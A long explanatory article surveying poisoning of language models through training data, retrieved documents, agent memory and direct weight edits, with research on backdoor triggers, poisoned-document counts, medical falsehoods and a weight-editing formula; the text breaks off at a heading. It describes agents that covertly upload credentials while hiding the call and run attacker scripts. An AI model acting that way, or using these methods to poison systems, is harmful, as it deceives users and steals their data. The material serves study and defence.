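# Poisoned training data and poisoned memory in language models, and abstaining from unsupported claims as a defence

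## Where a language model's claims come from, and where they can be corrupted

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, after which it can answer questions and summarise documents. A model connected to tools such as a browser or an email account can also carry out tasks, and is then called an agent. The model's claims depend on text written by other people, most of whom the system's operator does not know. Poisoning means planting content in that text so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants, for instance by repeating a falsehood or taking an action its user never asked for.

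An attacker can plant poisoned content in the data that trains the model, in the documents a system fetches to answer a question, or in the notes an agent keeps from one session to the next. Different people can write to each of these places, and a change that is nearly permanent in one may take a minute to delete in another. Defenders can try to keep each place free of poisoned content. They can also check the model's claims against evidence they think the attacker cannot alter, and withhold any claim that the evidence does not support.

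### The weights

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which text it predicts. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over text collected largely from the web and adjusts the weights to make each word that came next a little more probable. Fine-tuning adjusts them further on a much smaller set of examples, typically sample conversations and human judgements of answers, to make the model follow instructions or to specialise it. What the model learns is called its parametric knowledge, and it is stored in the weights rather than as a list of facts with sources. If thousands of pages name the same city as a country's capital, the weights make that answer likely but don't record which pages it came from.

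Anyone who can get text into the collection can therefore influence the weights, at least slightly. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* describes two ways to do this without breaking into any computer system. In split-view poisoning, the attacker buys an expired web domain that a dataset's index still lists, so the next crawl fetches the attacker's pages instead of the originals. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker changes an entry in a publicly editable source just before the dataset's compilers take their snapshot, so a correction comes too late. Fine-tuning data has fewer authors, chiefly data vendors, paid annotators, and users whose conversations or ratings the developer uses for training. How practical these attacks are depends on how many documents an attacker needs, which experiments on backdoors have measured.

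A change to the weights lasts as long as that version of the model does, and it reaches everyone who uses it. Taking the offending page off the web afterwards does nothing to a model that has already trained on it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from a US non-profit research organisation, makes the same point: the behaviour may outlast access to the poisoned data. To undo the change, the developer must retrain without the bad data or train further in the hope of overwriting its effect, and either course presupposes that somebody has noticed. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* warns that a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is in the input, may leave the model's conduct untouched until that cue arrives. Ordinary testing is then likely to miss it. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a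 non-profit foundation best known for its ranked lists of software risks.)

### Retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, gives the model relevant passages to read with each question. The operator splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. The system embeds each question in the same way, finds the nearest passages, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model's answer then draws on both its weights and its context window, which is all the text it can read at once. Companies use RAG to let a general model answer from their own manuals, or from this week's prices, which are too recent to be in its training data.

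More people may be able to add text to the documents an AI system searches than their owner realises. MITRE lists email, shared drives and ticketing systems such as Jira among the applications through which an outsider can place text that an AI system will later index. For example, a customer can add text by filing a support ticket. If the system searches the open web, anyone with a website can add text too.

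A planted passage has no effect until someone asks a question similar enough for the system to fetch it, and much of the effort in attacks on retrieval goes into getting it fetched. The passage remains available, possibly to many users, for as long as it is in the index. Repairing the index is far easier than repairing a model's weights. Once the operator deletes the passage and its embedding, later answers no longer draw on it. OWASP recommends keeping user-supplied information in such a store because operators can adjust it without retraining the model. Most of the work is in finding the passage, which is also easier than with weights if the system logs the passages it fetched for each answer.

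### An agent's persistent memory

Persistent memory consists of entries that an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. Without some form of memory, a model starts each session with no record of earlier ones. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) divide these entries into facts about the user or the environment, records of past tasks and their outcomes, and procedures, which are reusable instructions that the agent loads when a matching task comes up. They describe a memory system as a triple (*S*, *W*, *R*), where *S* is the store, *W* is a write function that turns the agent's current context into an update of the store, and *R* is a retrieval function that takes a query and returns a subset of the stored entries.

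*R* works much as retrieval does in RAG, but *W* differs in an important way. People write the documents in a company's index, whereas the agent writes its own memory from whatever its context contains, including web pages, emails and tool outputs from outsiders. An attacker therefore does not need access to *S*. They can put text where the agent will read it and get the agent to save it. There are several ways to do this, and some involve no explicit instruction to remember anything.

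Text also gains authority when it is saved to an agent's memory. A careful agent might discount a sentence on an unknown website, but the same sentence in memory looks like the agent's own prior knowledge. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* calls stored text a "privileged input" for this reason. Researchers at Cisco found an example in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and named it MemoryTrap. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a developer who copies a code repository, lets the agent help, and approves its suggestion to install some missing packages. Malicious content from the project then reaches the agent's memory, its global configuration of hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments), and the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions that the model treats as most trustworthy. From there it could shape later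 sessions in unrelated projects, even after a reboot. Anthropic's fix, in version 2.1.50, removed user memories from the system prompt. This lowers the authority of a poisoned memory but does not prevent the agent from saving one.

Deleting a bad entry is as simple as deleting a passage from an index if someone can identify it, but Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where each entry came from and who handled it. Deletion is also not always enough. Hermes, one of the two agents they study, revises its stored procedures after using them, so later versions of a poisoned procedure can build on the step the attacker introduced.

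Memory also matters because the industry increasingly uses it to adapt agents without retraining the underlying model, as Sotiropoulos (2026) points out in *Agentic Security*. Agents now learn during use what a developer would once have taught them by fine-tuning. The risks of fine-tuning therefore move from a controlled training pipeline into daily operation, where often nobody reviews what the agent has learned.

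### Poisoning, prompt injection and hallucination

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines prompt injection as input altering a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. In the classic case, an agent asked to summarise a web page follows instructions hidden in it. This is possible because a model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text, with no reliable marking of which is which. Dash and colleagues note that injected text must be in the context every time it is to have an effect, while memory poisoning needs only one successful write.

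The same attack can involve both injection and poisoning. An injected instruction may tell the agent to save something to memory, where the poisoned entry remains after the page that carried the instruction is gone, as in MemoryTrap. Poisoned retrieval is harder to classify. Like an injection, the planted passage has to be in the model's context each time it influences an answer, but the attacker plants it only once and the victim's own system delivers it after that. The passage also need not contain any instruction. A document that states a wrong dosage or account number in the same tone as the rest of the collection is poison but not an injection, and a filter that looks for commands will not detect it.

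Hallucinations are false statements that a model produces with no attacker involved. Models generate plausible text, which is sometimes wrong where their knowledge is thin. According to Sotiropoulos, an OpenAI paper found that an emphasis on supplying answers makes the problem worse. A hallucinated claim and a poisoned one may look identical to a user, but a document may well state the poisoned one clearly. Comparing an answer with the passages that the system retrieved can therefore expose a hallucination, but it will not catch a falsehood that an attacker put into those passages. OWASP's advice on poisoning briefly reflects this difference. It recommends RAG and grounding (tying answers to source material) against hallucination, and separately recommends validating a model's outputs against trusted sources to detect poisoning.

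### The catalogue entries

Practitioners usually refer to these threats by their codes. OWASP publishes a Top 10 for LLM Applications and, since December 2025, a separate *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). MITRE's ATLAS lists attacks as numbered techniques, without ranking them. Four entries are most relevant here.

| Entry | Catalogue | What it covers |
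|---|---|---|
| LLM04:2025, Data and Model Poisoning | OWASP, LLM list | Manipulation of pretraining, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases |
| ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning | OWASP, agentic list | Planting false or hostile content in RAG stores, memory or context windows, with effects across sessions or agents |
| AML.T0020, Training Data Poisoning | MITRE ATLAS | Adding, removing or altering training and fine-tuning data, labels or feedback |
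| AML.T0080, AI Agent Context Poisoning | MITRE ATLAS | Lasting manipulation of an agent's context, through its memory or through earlier messages in a thread |

Older references call AML.T0020 "Poison Training Data", its name before the July 2026 release of ATLAS. AML.T0020 corresponds closely to the data half of LLM04. The model half, where someone tampers directly with a finished model's weights, has its own ATLAS entry, Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000). MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080) and ASI06 both cover poisoned memory. The MITRE entry also covers ordinary conversation threads, because a model that rereads earlier messages will keep rereading a hostile one until the thread ends.

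Poisoned retrieval, such as a false document in a company's search index, could fall under any of three OWASP entries. LLM04 mentions embedding data, ASI06 names RAG stores, and LLM08:2025 (Vector and Embedding Weaknesses) covers the injection of malicious content into the retrieval pipeline, as *SMSR (2026)*, a paper on defending agent memory, points out. In ATLAS, the false document would more naturally fall under AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), which expressly includes false information as well as hostile instructions. MITRE also grades techniques by maturity. It grades training data poisoning as "Realized", the label for techniques with real incidents behind them, but AML.T0099 as only "Feasible".

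According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, OWASP's LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and its agentic list applies once the model has tools and carries memory between sessions. The two lists now overlap somewhat, because the prompt injection entry in the newest edition of the LLM list also covers persistence in memory, as Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports.

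That edition, which OWASP (2026) released in August, also changed the numbering. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* puts data and model poisoning fifth, and both Respan and Invicti give its code as LLM05:2026. The announcement by OWASP (2026) mentions updated rankings but does not print the full order. It does quote Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity as saying that excessive agency is now number three, which matches the order reported in the press. The evidence for the move to fifth place is therefore good, though it comes from secondary sources. The move is weak evidence that poisoning has become less dangerous, because OWASP weighed a vote of practitioners against incident records, and the two did not always agree. Prompt injection, for example, kept first place despite relatively few recorded incidents.

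### Withholding an unsupported claim

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security (2026)* gives an example in which an agent reads a malicious document and stores its claim that a user, Alice, has temporary administrator rights over every database. When Alice later requests some data, the agent retrieves the entry and gives her access she should not have. Suppose the agent must first run a grounding check, which tests whether a given body of evidence supports a claim, and may count only the company's register of access rights as evidence. The register is trusted because only a few administrators can edit it, and the attacker is presumably not one of them. If the register records the temporary rights, the claim is supported. If it states that Alice has only ordinary rights, the claim is refuted, and if it has no current entry for her, the evidence is insufficient. In the last two cases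 the agent abstains, which means it neither repeats the claim nor acts on it, though it can refer the request to an administrator. The check works without anyone finding the malicious document or recognising the stored entry as hostile, and it would also catch the same claim if the agent had hallucinated it. However, it depends on the register being correct and up to date. An attacker who can edit the register can get the false claim accepted, and if a manager really has granted Alice the rights but nobody has recorded them, the agent will still abstain.

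## Backdoors planted through training data

A backdoor's trigger is the cue that activates it. It may be a string of characters that nobody would type by accident, or something as ordinary as the current year. An attacker can plant a backdoor by writing documents that show the trigger together with the desired behaviour and getting them into a developer's training data.

### How a trigger becomes tied to a behaviour

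Suppose an attacker wants the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain odd string appears. Each poisoned document has normal text, then the string, then random characters. At first the model gives the gibberish a very low probability, because ordinary text hardly ever turns into gibberish, so the error is large and training makes a large correction to the weights. Only the string reliably predicts the gibberish, because it appears in every poisoned document and not in clean ones, while the opening text varies between poisoned documents and resembles text that continues normally elsewhere. Over many corrections, the link from the string to the gibberish grows stronger and other links cancel out. Clean documents do little to weaken this link, because they never show the string followed by normal text.

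Some researchers have looked for this link inside the finished Gaperon models, whose developers deliberately planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A Latin phrase of nine tokens (word fragments) switches the output from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that, in the first 10 to 20% of the layers of the 8-billion-parameter version, attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, combine the trigger's tokens into a representation of the whole phrase at the last position. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compared versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters and found that the heads responding to a trigger overlap substantially with those that normally represent the output language. The model can already write French, so the backdoor only has to connect a new cue to that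 ability. This may partly explain why a few examples are enough, but both papers study only language switching, and a behaviour the model cannot yet produce may have no existing heads to reuse.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a model simple enough to solve exactly, a single neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a fraction *π* of one class, shifts each point by a trigger of strength *α*, and gives it the wrong label. If the neuron can only draw a straight boundary, the *α* needed for a given success rate grows as *π*^(−1/2). If it can also learn a feature of its own, that feature becomes a detector for the trigger, and the required *α* grows only as *π*^(−1/4). Cutting the poisoned fraction by a factor of 10,000 then requires a trigger 10 times stronger instead of 100 times. In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs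 changes only by an amount of order *π*², which is tiny when *π* is small. The theory therefore explains why a very small share of poison can work, but it doesn't predict that a fixed number of examples is enough, because the required strength still rises as the fraction falls.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Developers test a model on benchmark questions and sample conversations. These contain the trigger only by chance, and developers cannot try every possible string, so the tests usually measure only behaviour that the attacker did not change. *PoisonForge* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models with 10 poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, to bias their answers on particular kinds of task. The poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the originals on three standard benchmarks, and the bias appeared in unrelated tasks only 0.47% of the time on average.

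The same holds for a much more harmful behaviour. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned agents that work normally until the system date reaches a chosen year. From then on, the agents make the tool call the user asked for and add a second one that uploads the user's credentials. They did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. In the main test, none of their replies mentioned the second call, so a grounding check on the reply would have found no false claim to withhold. On untriggered requests, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model made the intended tool call 89.3% of the time, against 87.5% for a model fine-tuned on the same conversations without the poison. The training loss, which measures how well a model fits its training data, did not reveal the backdoor either. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with losses within 0.007 of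 each other, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

Large amounts of poisoned data do harm a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) pretrained models on randomly corrupted data, at higher rates than attackers use, and measured perplexity, a score that rises as a model finds text harder to predict. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law, *Cε*^*a*, where *ε* is the poisoned share of the data and *a* varies with model size and training time. If a backdoor depends instead on the number of poisoned documents, then it is no harder to plant in a larger corpus, but it is harder to notice, because the same documents are a smaller share of the data and do less general damage.

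### From a share of the web to a number of documents

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption for the two routes introduced in the previous section. For split-view poisoning, they examined ten image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought enough expired domains to control between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each, and $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a widely used collection of captioned images. For frontrunning, they showed that Wikipedia's snapshots are taken article by article in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore time an edit to the minute, so that the snapshot is likely to capture it before moderators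 undo it, which takes them a few minutes on average.

Both routes have fairly easy remedies. A dataset's maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of every item so that downloaders can detect any change, and six of the ten datasets adopted this. However, this check also rejects harmless changes, such as a resized image. Wikipedia could take its snapshots in random order, or hold back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them.

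In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested how this kind of access could affect a language model. They estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of one open training corpus, so the attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that corpus. They pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example conversations, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to favour the better of two answers.

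One of their backdoors made the model produce gibberish, another made it repeat the private text of the prompt, and a third made it comply with harmful requests. (They also tried to shift the model's beliefs without a trigger, which the next section covers.) After both SFT and DPO, the gibberish trigger worked on up to 100% of prompts, counting any response with a perplexity above 100 as a success. It still worked when they cut the poison to 0.001%. The prompt-repeating backdoor also survived, but the harmful-request backdoor did not make the models measurably less safe.

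If an attacker has to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, larger models should be safer, because they train on more data and the attacker would have to poison more of it. Zhang and colleagues could not test whether the share or the absolute amount matters, because they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) held the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the clean data. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They tested each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at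 random positions, using three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 training runs.

The trigger was meant to make the models produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuation by more than 50, enough to make the text noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The models acquired the backdoor at similar stages of training, most clearly with 500 poisoned documents, which suggests that it appears once a model has seen a certain number of them.

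The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, which was 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters × 20 tokens per parameter), and 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion tokens. The share was about 22 times smaller for the largest model, but the attack was no less effective. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the larger corpus, they would need 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length.

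To see whether this held for another behaviour, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway checkpoint. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, but the attack success rate, the share of triggered outputs that changed language, again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, when they packed many poisoned examples into the same training batch (the group of texts behind each adjustment of the weights), the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of separate adjustments. This would rarely hinder an attacker whose documents are scattered across the web.

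They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they planted a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. When they kept the number of poisoned examples fixed, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. GPT-3.5-turbo behaved similarly when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public interface. Both models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

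These results cover only simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure them directly after pretraining. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training (the fine-tuning and safety training that come before release), so they did not show that a backdoor planted with 250 documents would remain in a finished assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the finding as one about "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the finding does not prove 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing policy in a frontier model.

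### Getting 250 documents into the corpus

An attacker must also post far more than 250 documents to get 250 into the training data, because developers discard most of what they collect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would get through. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. They then planted comments in saved copies of pages and ran the copies through the text extraction and filters behind an open training corpus. Extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three percentages gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. Graf and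 colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

The estimate may be too favourable to the attacker. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, so a page with one planted comment may have much less effect than one of the original 250 documents. Some sites may also have defences against bots that the saved copies do not show. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite the collected text, as a developer might before training, this removed the gibberish poison. About two-thirds of planted opinions survived, however, so rewriting protects less well against poison that reads like normal prose.

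### More demanding behaviours

Experiments from 2026 suggest that the number of examples needed varies considerably with the behaviour. Pallakonda and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning for their hidden tool call 161 times on a 4-billion-parameter model, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the model made the hidden call on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached that level, even when poison made up nearly half of the data, but runs with about 1,000 or more commonly did. The share of poison showed no steady relation to success, which supports the view that the number matters, although the benign data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning by Souly and colleagues.

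The benign conversations instead taught the model when not to make the hidden call. Of the 36 successfully backdoored models that had at least as many benign conversations as poisoned ones, 31 made the call on no more than 2% of untriggered requests. Of the 27 trained on more poisoned conversations than benign ones, only 7 stayed at or below 2%. An attacker who adds too much poison therefore gets a model that misbehaves in ordinary use, where testers can catch it.

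Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful rule in a model's pretraining data, then built a command-line agent on the model. The rule was to download and run a script from an attacker's address whenever the agent met the trigger. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then applied SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (training on tasks that reward success) using only clean data. The attack counted as successful on a prompt if the agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts. With 0.1% poisoned data, the attack on the largest agent succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string inside an unrelated task. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked much better than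 imitation conversations, which reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger.

When Hu and colleagues lowered the poison to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. That is ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, but the documents were much shorter, and their total of 500,000 tokens is close to Souly and colleagues' 420,000. A similar amount of text therefore produced a complete gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment and almost no harmful action in Hu and colleagues'. The comparison is rough, because Hu and colleagues measured success after post-training and Souly and colleagues before it, but it is good reason not to assume that 250 documents can plant any behaviour at all. It does not refute the constant-number finding, because Hu and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, used the same amount of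 data for every model size and so did not test whether the number needed grows with the corpus.

Some behaviours can be planted with far fewer examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made models comply with over 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger. The figures below come from different models and measures of success, so they show only the rough scale.

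| Experiment | Stage poisoned | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonForge* | Fine-tuning | Biased answers on chosen tasks | 10 | 38.8% success on average over 12 models |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Fine-tuning | Complying with harmful requests | 90 | Over 90% success |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | 250 | Success at every size up to 13 billion parameters |
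| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Hidden tool call | 750 to 1,000 | Range in which 90% success became possible |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Running the attacker's script | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts, after clean post-training |

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A backdoor planted in pretraining is useful to an attacker only if it survives the later stages of training. Further pretraining on clean data partly weakens it. Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor, then continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they compared only three mixtures and so drew no general rule.

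In the agents that Hu and colleagues built, clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest agent was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before SFT the rate was low, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Post-training therefore made the backdoor effective, and a developer who tested the pretrained model would have seen little sign of it, even with the right trigger.

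*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that further training weakened a backdoor but did not remove it. The researchers planted the backdoor in coding agents of 7 and 3 billion parameters by fine-tuning, and it worked on all triggered tests. Further fine-tuning on 5,000 clean task records cut its success rate to 40% in the larger agent and 49% in the smaller. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the rates were 44% and 55%. A variant designed to persist ended at 81% and 74%. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so the small rises during reinforcement learning may be due to chance.

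In other experiments, clean training removed the backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* found that clean DPO deactivated the harmful-request backdoor planted during SFT, and Zhang and colleagues had already found that the same kind of backdoor did not survive post-training. In both cases, the later training included many harmful requests with safe answers, so it trained the model directly on the behaviour the attacker wanted to change. Ordinary safety data covers gibberish and shell commands much less. This may be why those backdoors last longer, but none of these experiments tested the explanation, and earlier research on sleeper agents found that safety training failed to remove backdoors. Zhang and colleagues point out that this research planted its backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which may have made them harder to remove.

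The effect of model size is also unsettled. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the file-path trigger's success rate after all the clean training rose from 13.1% in the smallest agent to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite when they planted brand preferences that needed no trigger. After SFT, their smallest model kept about 40% of the planted bias, while their two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15%.

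## False facts learned from training data

False-fact poisoning is training-data poisoning that makes a model assert a falsehood without any trigger. Suppose an attacker wants people to think that a safe drug is dangerous. A model with a backdoor would say so only when the trigger appeared, so most users would never see the claim. A model that has learned the falsehood as a fact repeats it to anyone who asks about the drug, in the same tone as its other medical answers. The attacker does not need to get a trigger into the victim's input, but the attack is somewhat harder to hide, because anyone can look up the claim and a grounding check could catch it.

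A false fact also has to compete with correct statements in the clean text. There may be thousands of these about the drug, whereas a rare trigger string hardly ever appears in clean text. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless got such an attack to work, using text that favoured one product over another or misstated a fact. After SFT and DPO, the models still tended to favour that product or repeat the false fact.

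### Poisoned medical articles

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a public text collection for training language models. They classed its web crawls, code repositories and video subtitles as vulnerable and PubMed's research papers and abstracts as stable, based on whether an outsider could have added text while the data was being collected. PubMed supplies most of the medical terms in The Pile, but web pages also supply many.

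According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo write 50,000 articles in the style of genuine research that contradicted accepted medical guidance. The articles averaged 600 tokens and cost less than $100 in total. The researchers then pretrained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens and models of 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, replacing a small share of the ordinary text with these articles.

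To measure the damage, the researchers had each model continue short phrases about a disease, drug or procedure, and human reviewers judged whether the passages were harmful. The phrases used randomly chosen synonyms for each medical term, so the result did not depend on one wording. The smallest share of poisoned training tokens that significantly raised the rate of harmful passages was 0.001%, in a 4-billion-parameter model. That is about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 articles, which would cost less than $4 at the same price.

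A million tokens is the same order of magnitude as the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor, but an attacker spreading a medical falsehood may well need more poison as the corpus grows. Unlike a rare trigger, a familiar drug usually has more correct text about it in a larger corpus, which counters the falsehood. Alber and colleagues did not test this. Their models were also small and had no instruction training, so the experiment shows that cheap poison can corrupt such a model's medical knowledge, but not how much of the damage would reach users of a finished assistant. Three common remedies, including further fine-tuning on medical questions and answers, did not significantly reduce the harm.

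### Why medical benchmarks miss the damage

The corrupted models scored as well as the clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, partly because these benchmarks draw questions from all of medicine while the attacker changes only a few topics. The English test set of MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, has 1,273 questions. If 13 of them concerned the poisoned topics and the poisoning changed all 13 of the model's answers from right to wrong, its score would fall by about one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise.

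The question format also hides damage. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to give the correct option a higher probability than the other options. The planted falsehood may not be among them, so a model that often writes it in free text can still choose correctly. PubMedQA is even less suited to finding false facts because each question comes with a research abstract, and a model can do well by reading the abstract, whatever it learned in training. Models this small may also score so close to chance on exam questions that their scores have little room to fall.

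Free-text questions about the poisoned topics would reveal the problem, but a developer does not know which topics those are. The developer can avoid guessing by checking each claim as the model makes it. Alber and colleagues built such a check from a database of medical relationships.

### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who can alter the model file does not need to poison any data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, changed about 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false biomedical facts, for example that insulin treats low blood sugar. Their method treats part of one layer as a lookup table. Earlier steps in the model turn the subject, "insulin", into a list of numbers *k*, called the key. A weight matrix *W* then turns the key into a value *v* = *Wk*, which makes associated words such as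 "hyperglycaemia" (high blood sugar) more likely. The attacker searches for a new value *v*′ that makes the false completion as likely as possible, and replaces the matrix with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*′ − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*), where *u* = *C*⁻¹*k*.

Here *C* is a covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the keys vary together. Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*′, so the model now associates the subject with the falsehood. For any other key *q*, the output changes in proportion to *u*ᵀ*q*, so the model's other knowledge barely changes when that product is small.

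Han and colleagues tested editing 1,025 false facts into open models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. The edits made the false completion much more likely, even when the researchers rephrased the prompt, and left perplexity on other text unchanged. The models' free-text answers to related questions also moved closer in meaning to the false statement, but the researchers measured this with a similarity score, which may not distinguish a passage that asserts a claim from one that only discusses it. In a more demanding test, they inserted false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam. The edited Llama-3 8B answered 36.0% of the questions differently from the original model.

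This attack requires write access to the weights. A realistic attacker might download an open model, edit it, and upload it again as an improved medical version. Han and colleagues suggest detecting such edits by comparing the file's hash with that of the official release. This check cannot detect poisoned pretraining data, because the official release is then itself corrupted.

### Poisoned medical fine-tuning

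Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on real patient notes paired with harmful advice and compared it with copies fine-tuned on the same kind of notes paired with sound advice. The poisoned models recommended vaccination for 20.4% of patients, compared with 99.5% for the clean models, and a dangerous drug combination for 60.2%, compared with 0.5%. They also recommended ultrasound and MRI scans for 97% of patients, about twice the clean models' rate. These changes appeared without a trigger, and similar ones appeared on patient summaries from a second source.

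Yang and colleagues found that the poisoned and clean models performed at the same level on three medical benchmarks. That is broadly right, but two of the differences look too large to be chance. The model poisoned to recommend dangerous drug combinations scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, against 67.7% for its clean counterpart, with a standard error of about 1.5 points on each score. The model poisoned to discourage vaccination scored 3.7 points lower than its clean counterpart on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, where the standard errors were about 0.7 points. A hospital might notice these drops if it had both versions to compare, but the poisoned models' scores look respectable on their own.

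The attacker also needs to poison a large part of the fine-tuning data. The models in the benchmark comparison were trained only on poisoned examples. In experiments that varied the poisoned share, harmful recommendations rose with it, and for CT scans and X-rays they levelled off only when about 75% of the data was poisoned. The attack is therefore better suited to a dishonest data supplier or someone who publishes a ready-made medical model than to someone who can insert only a few examples.

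### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

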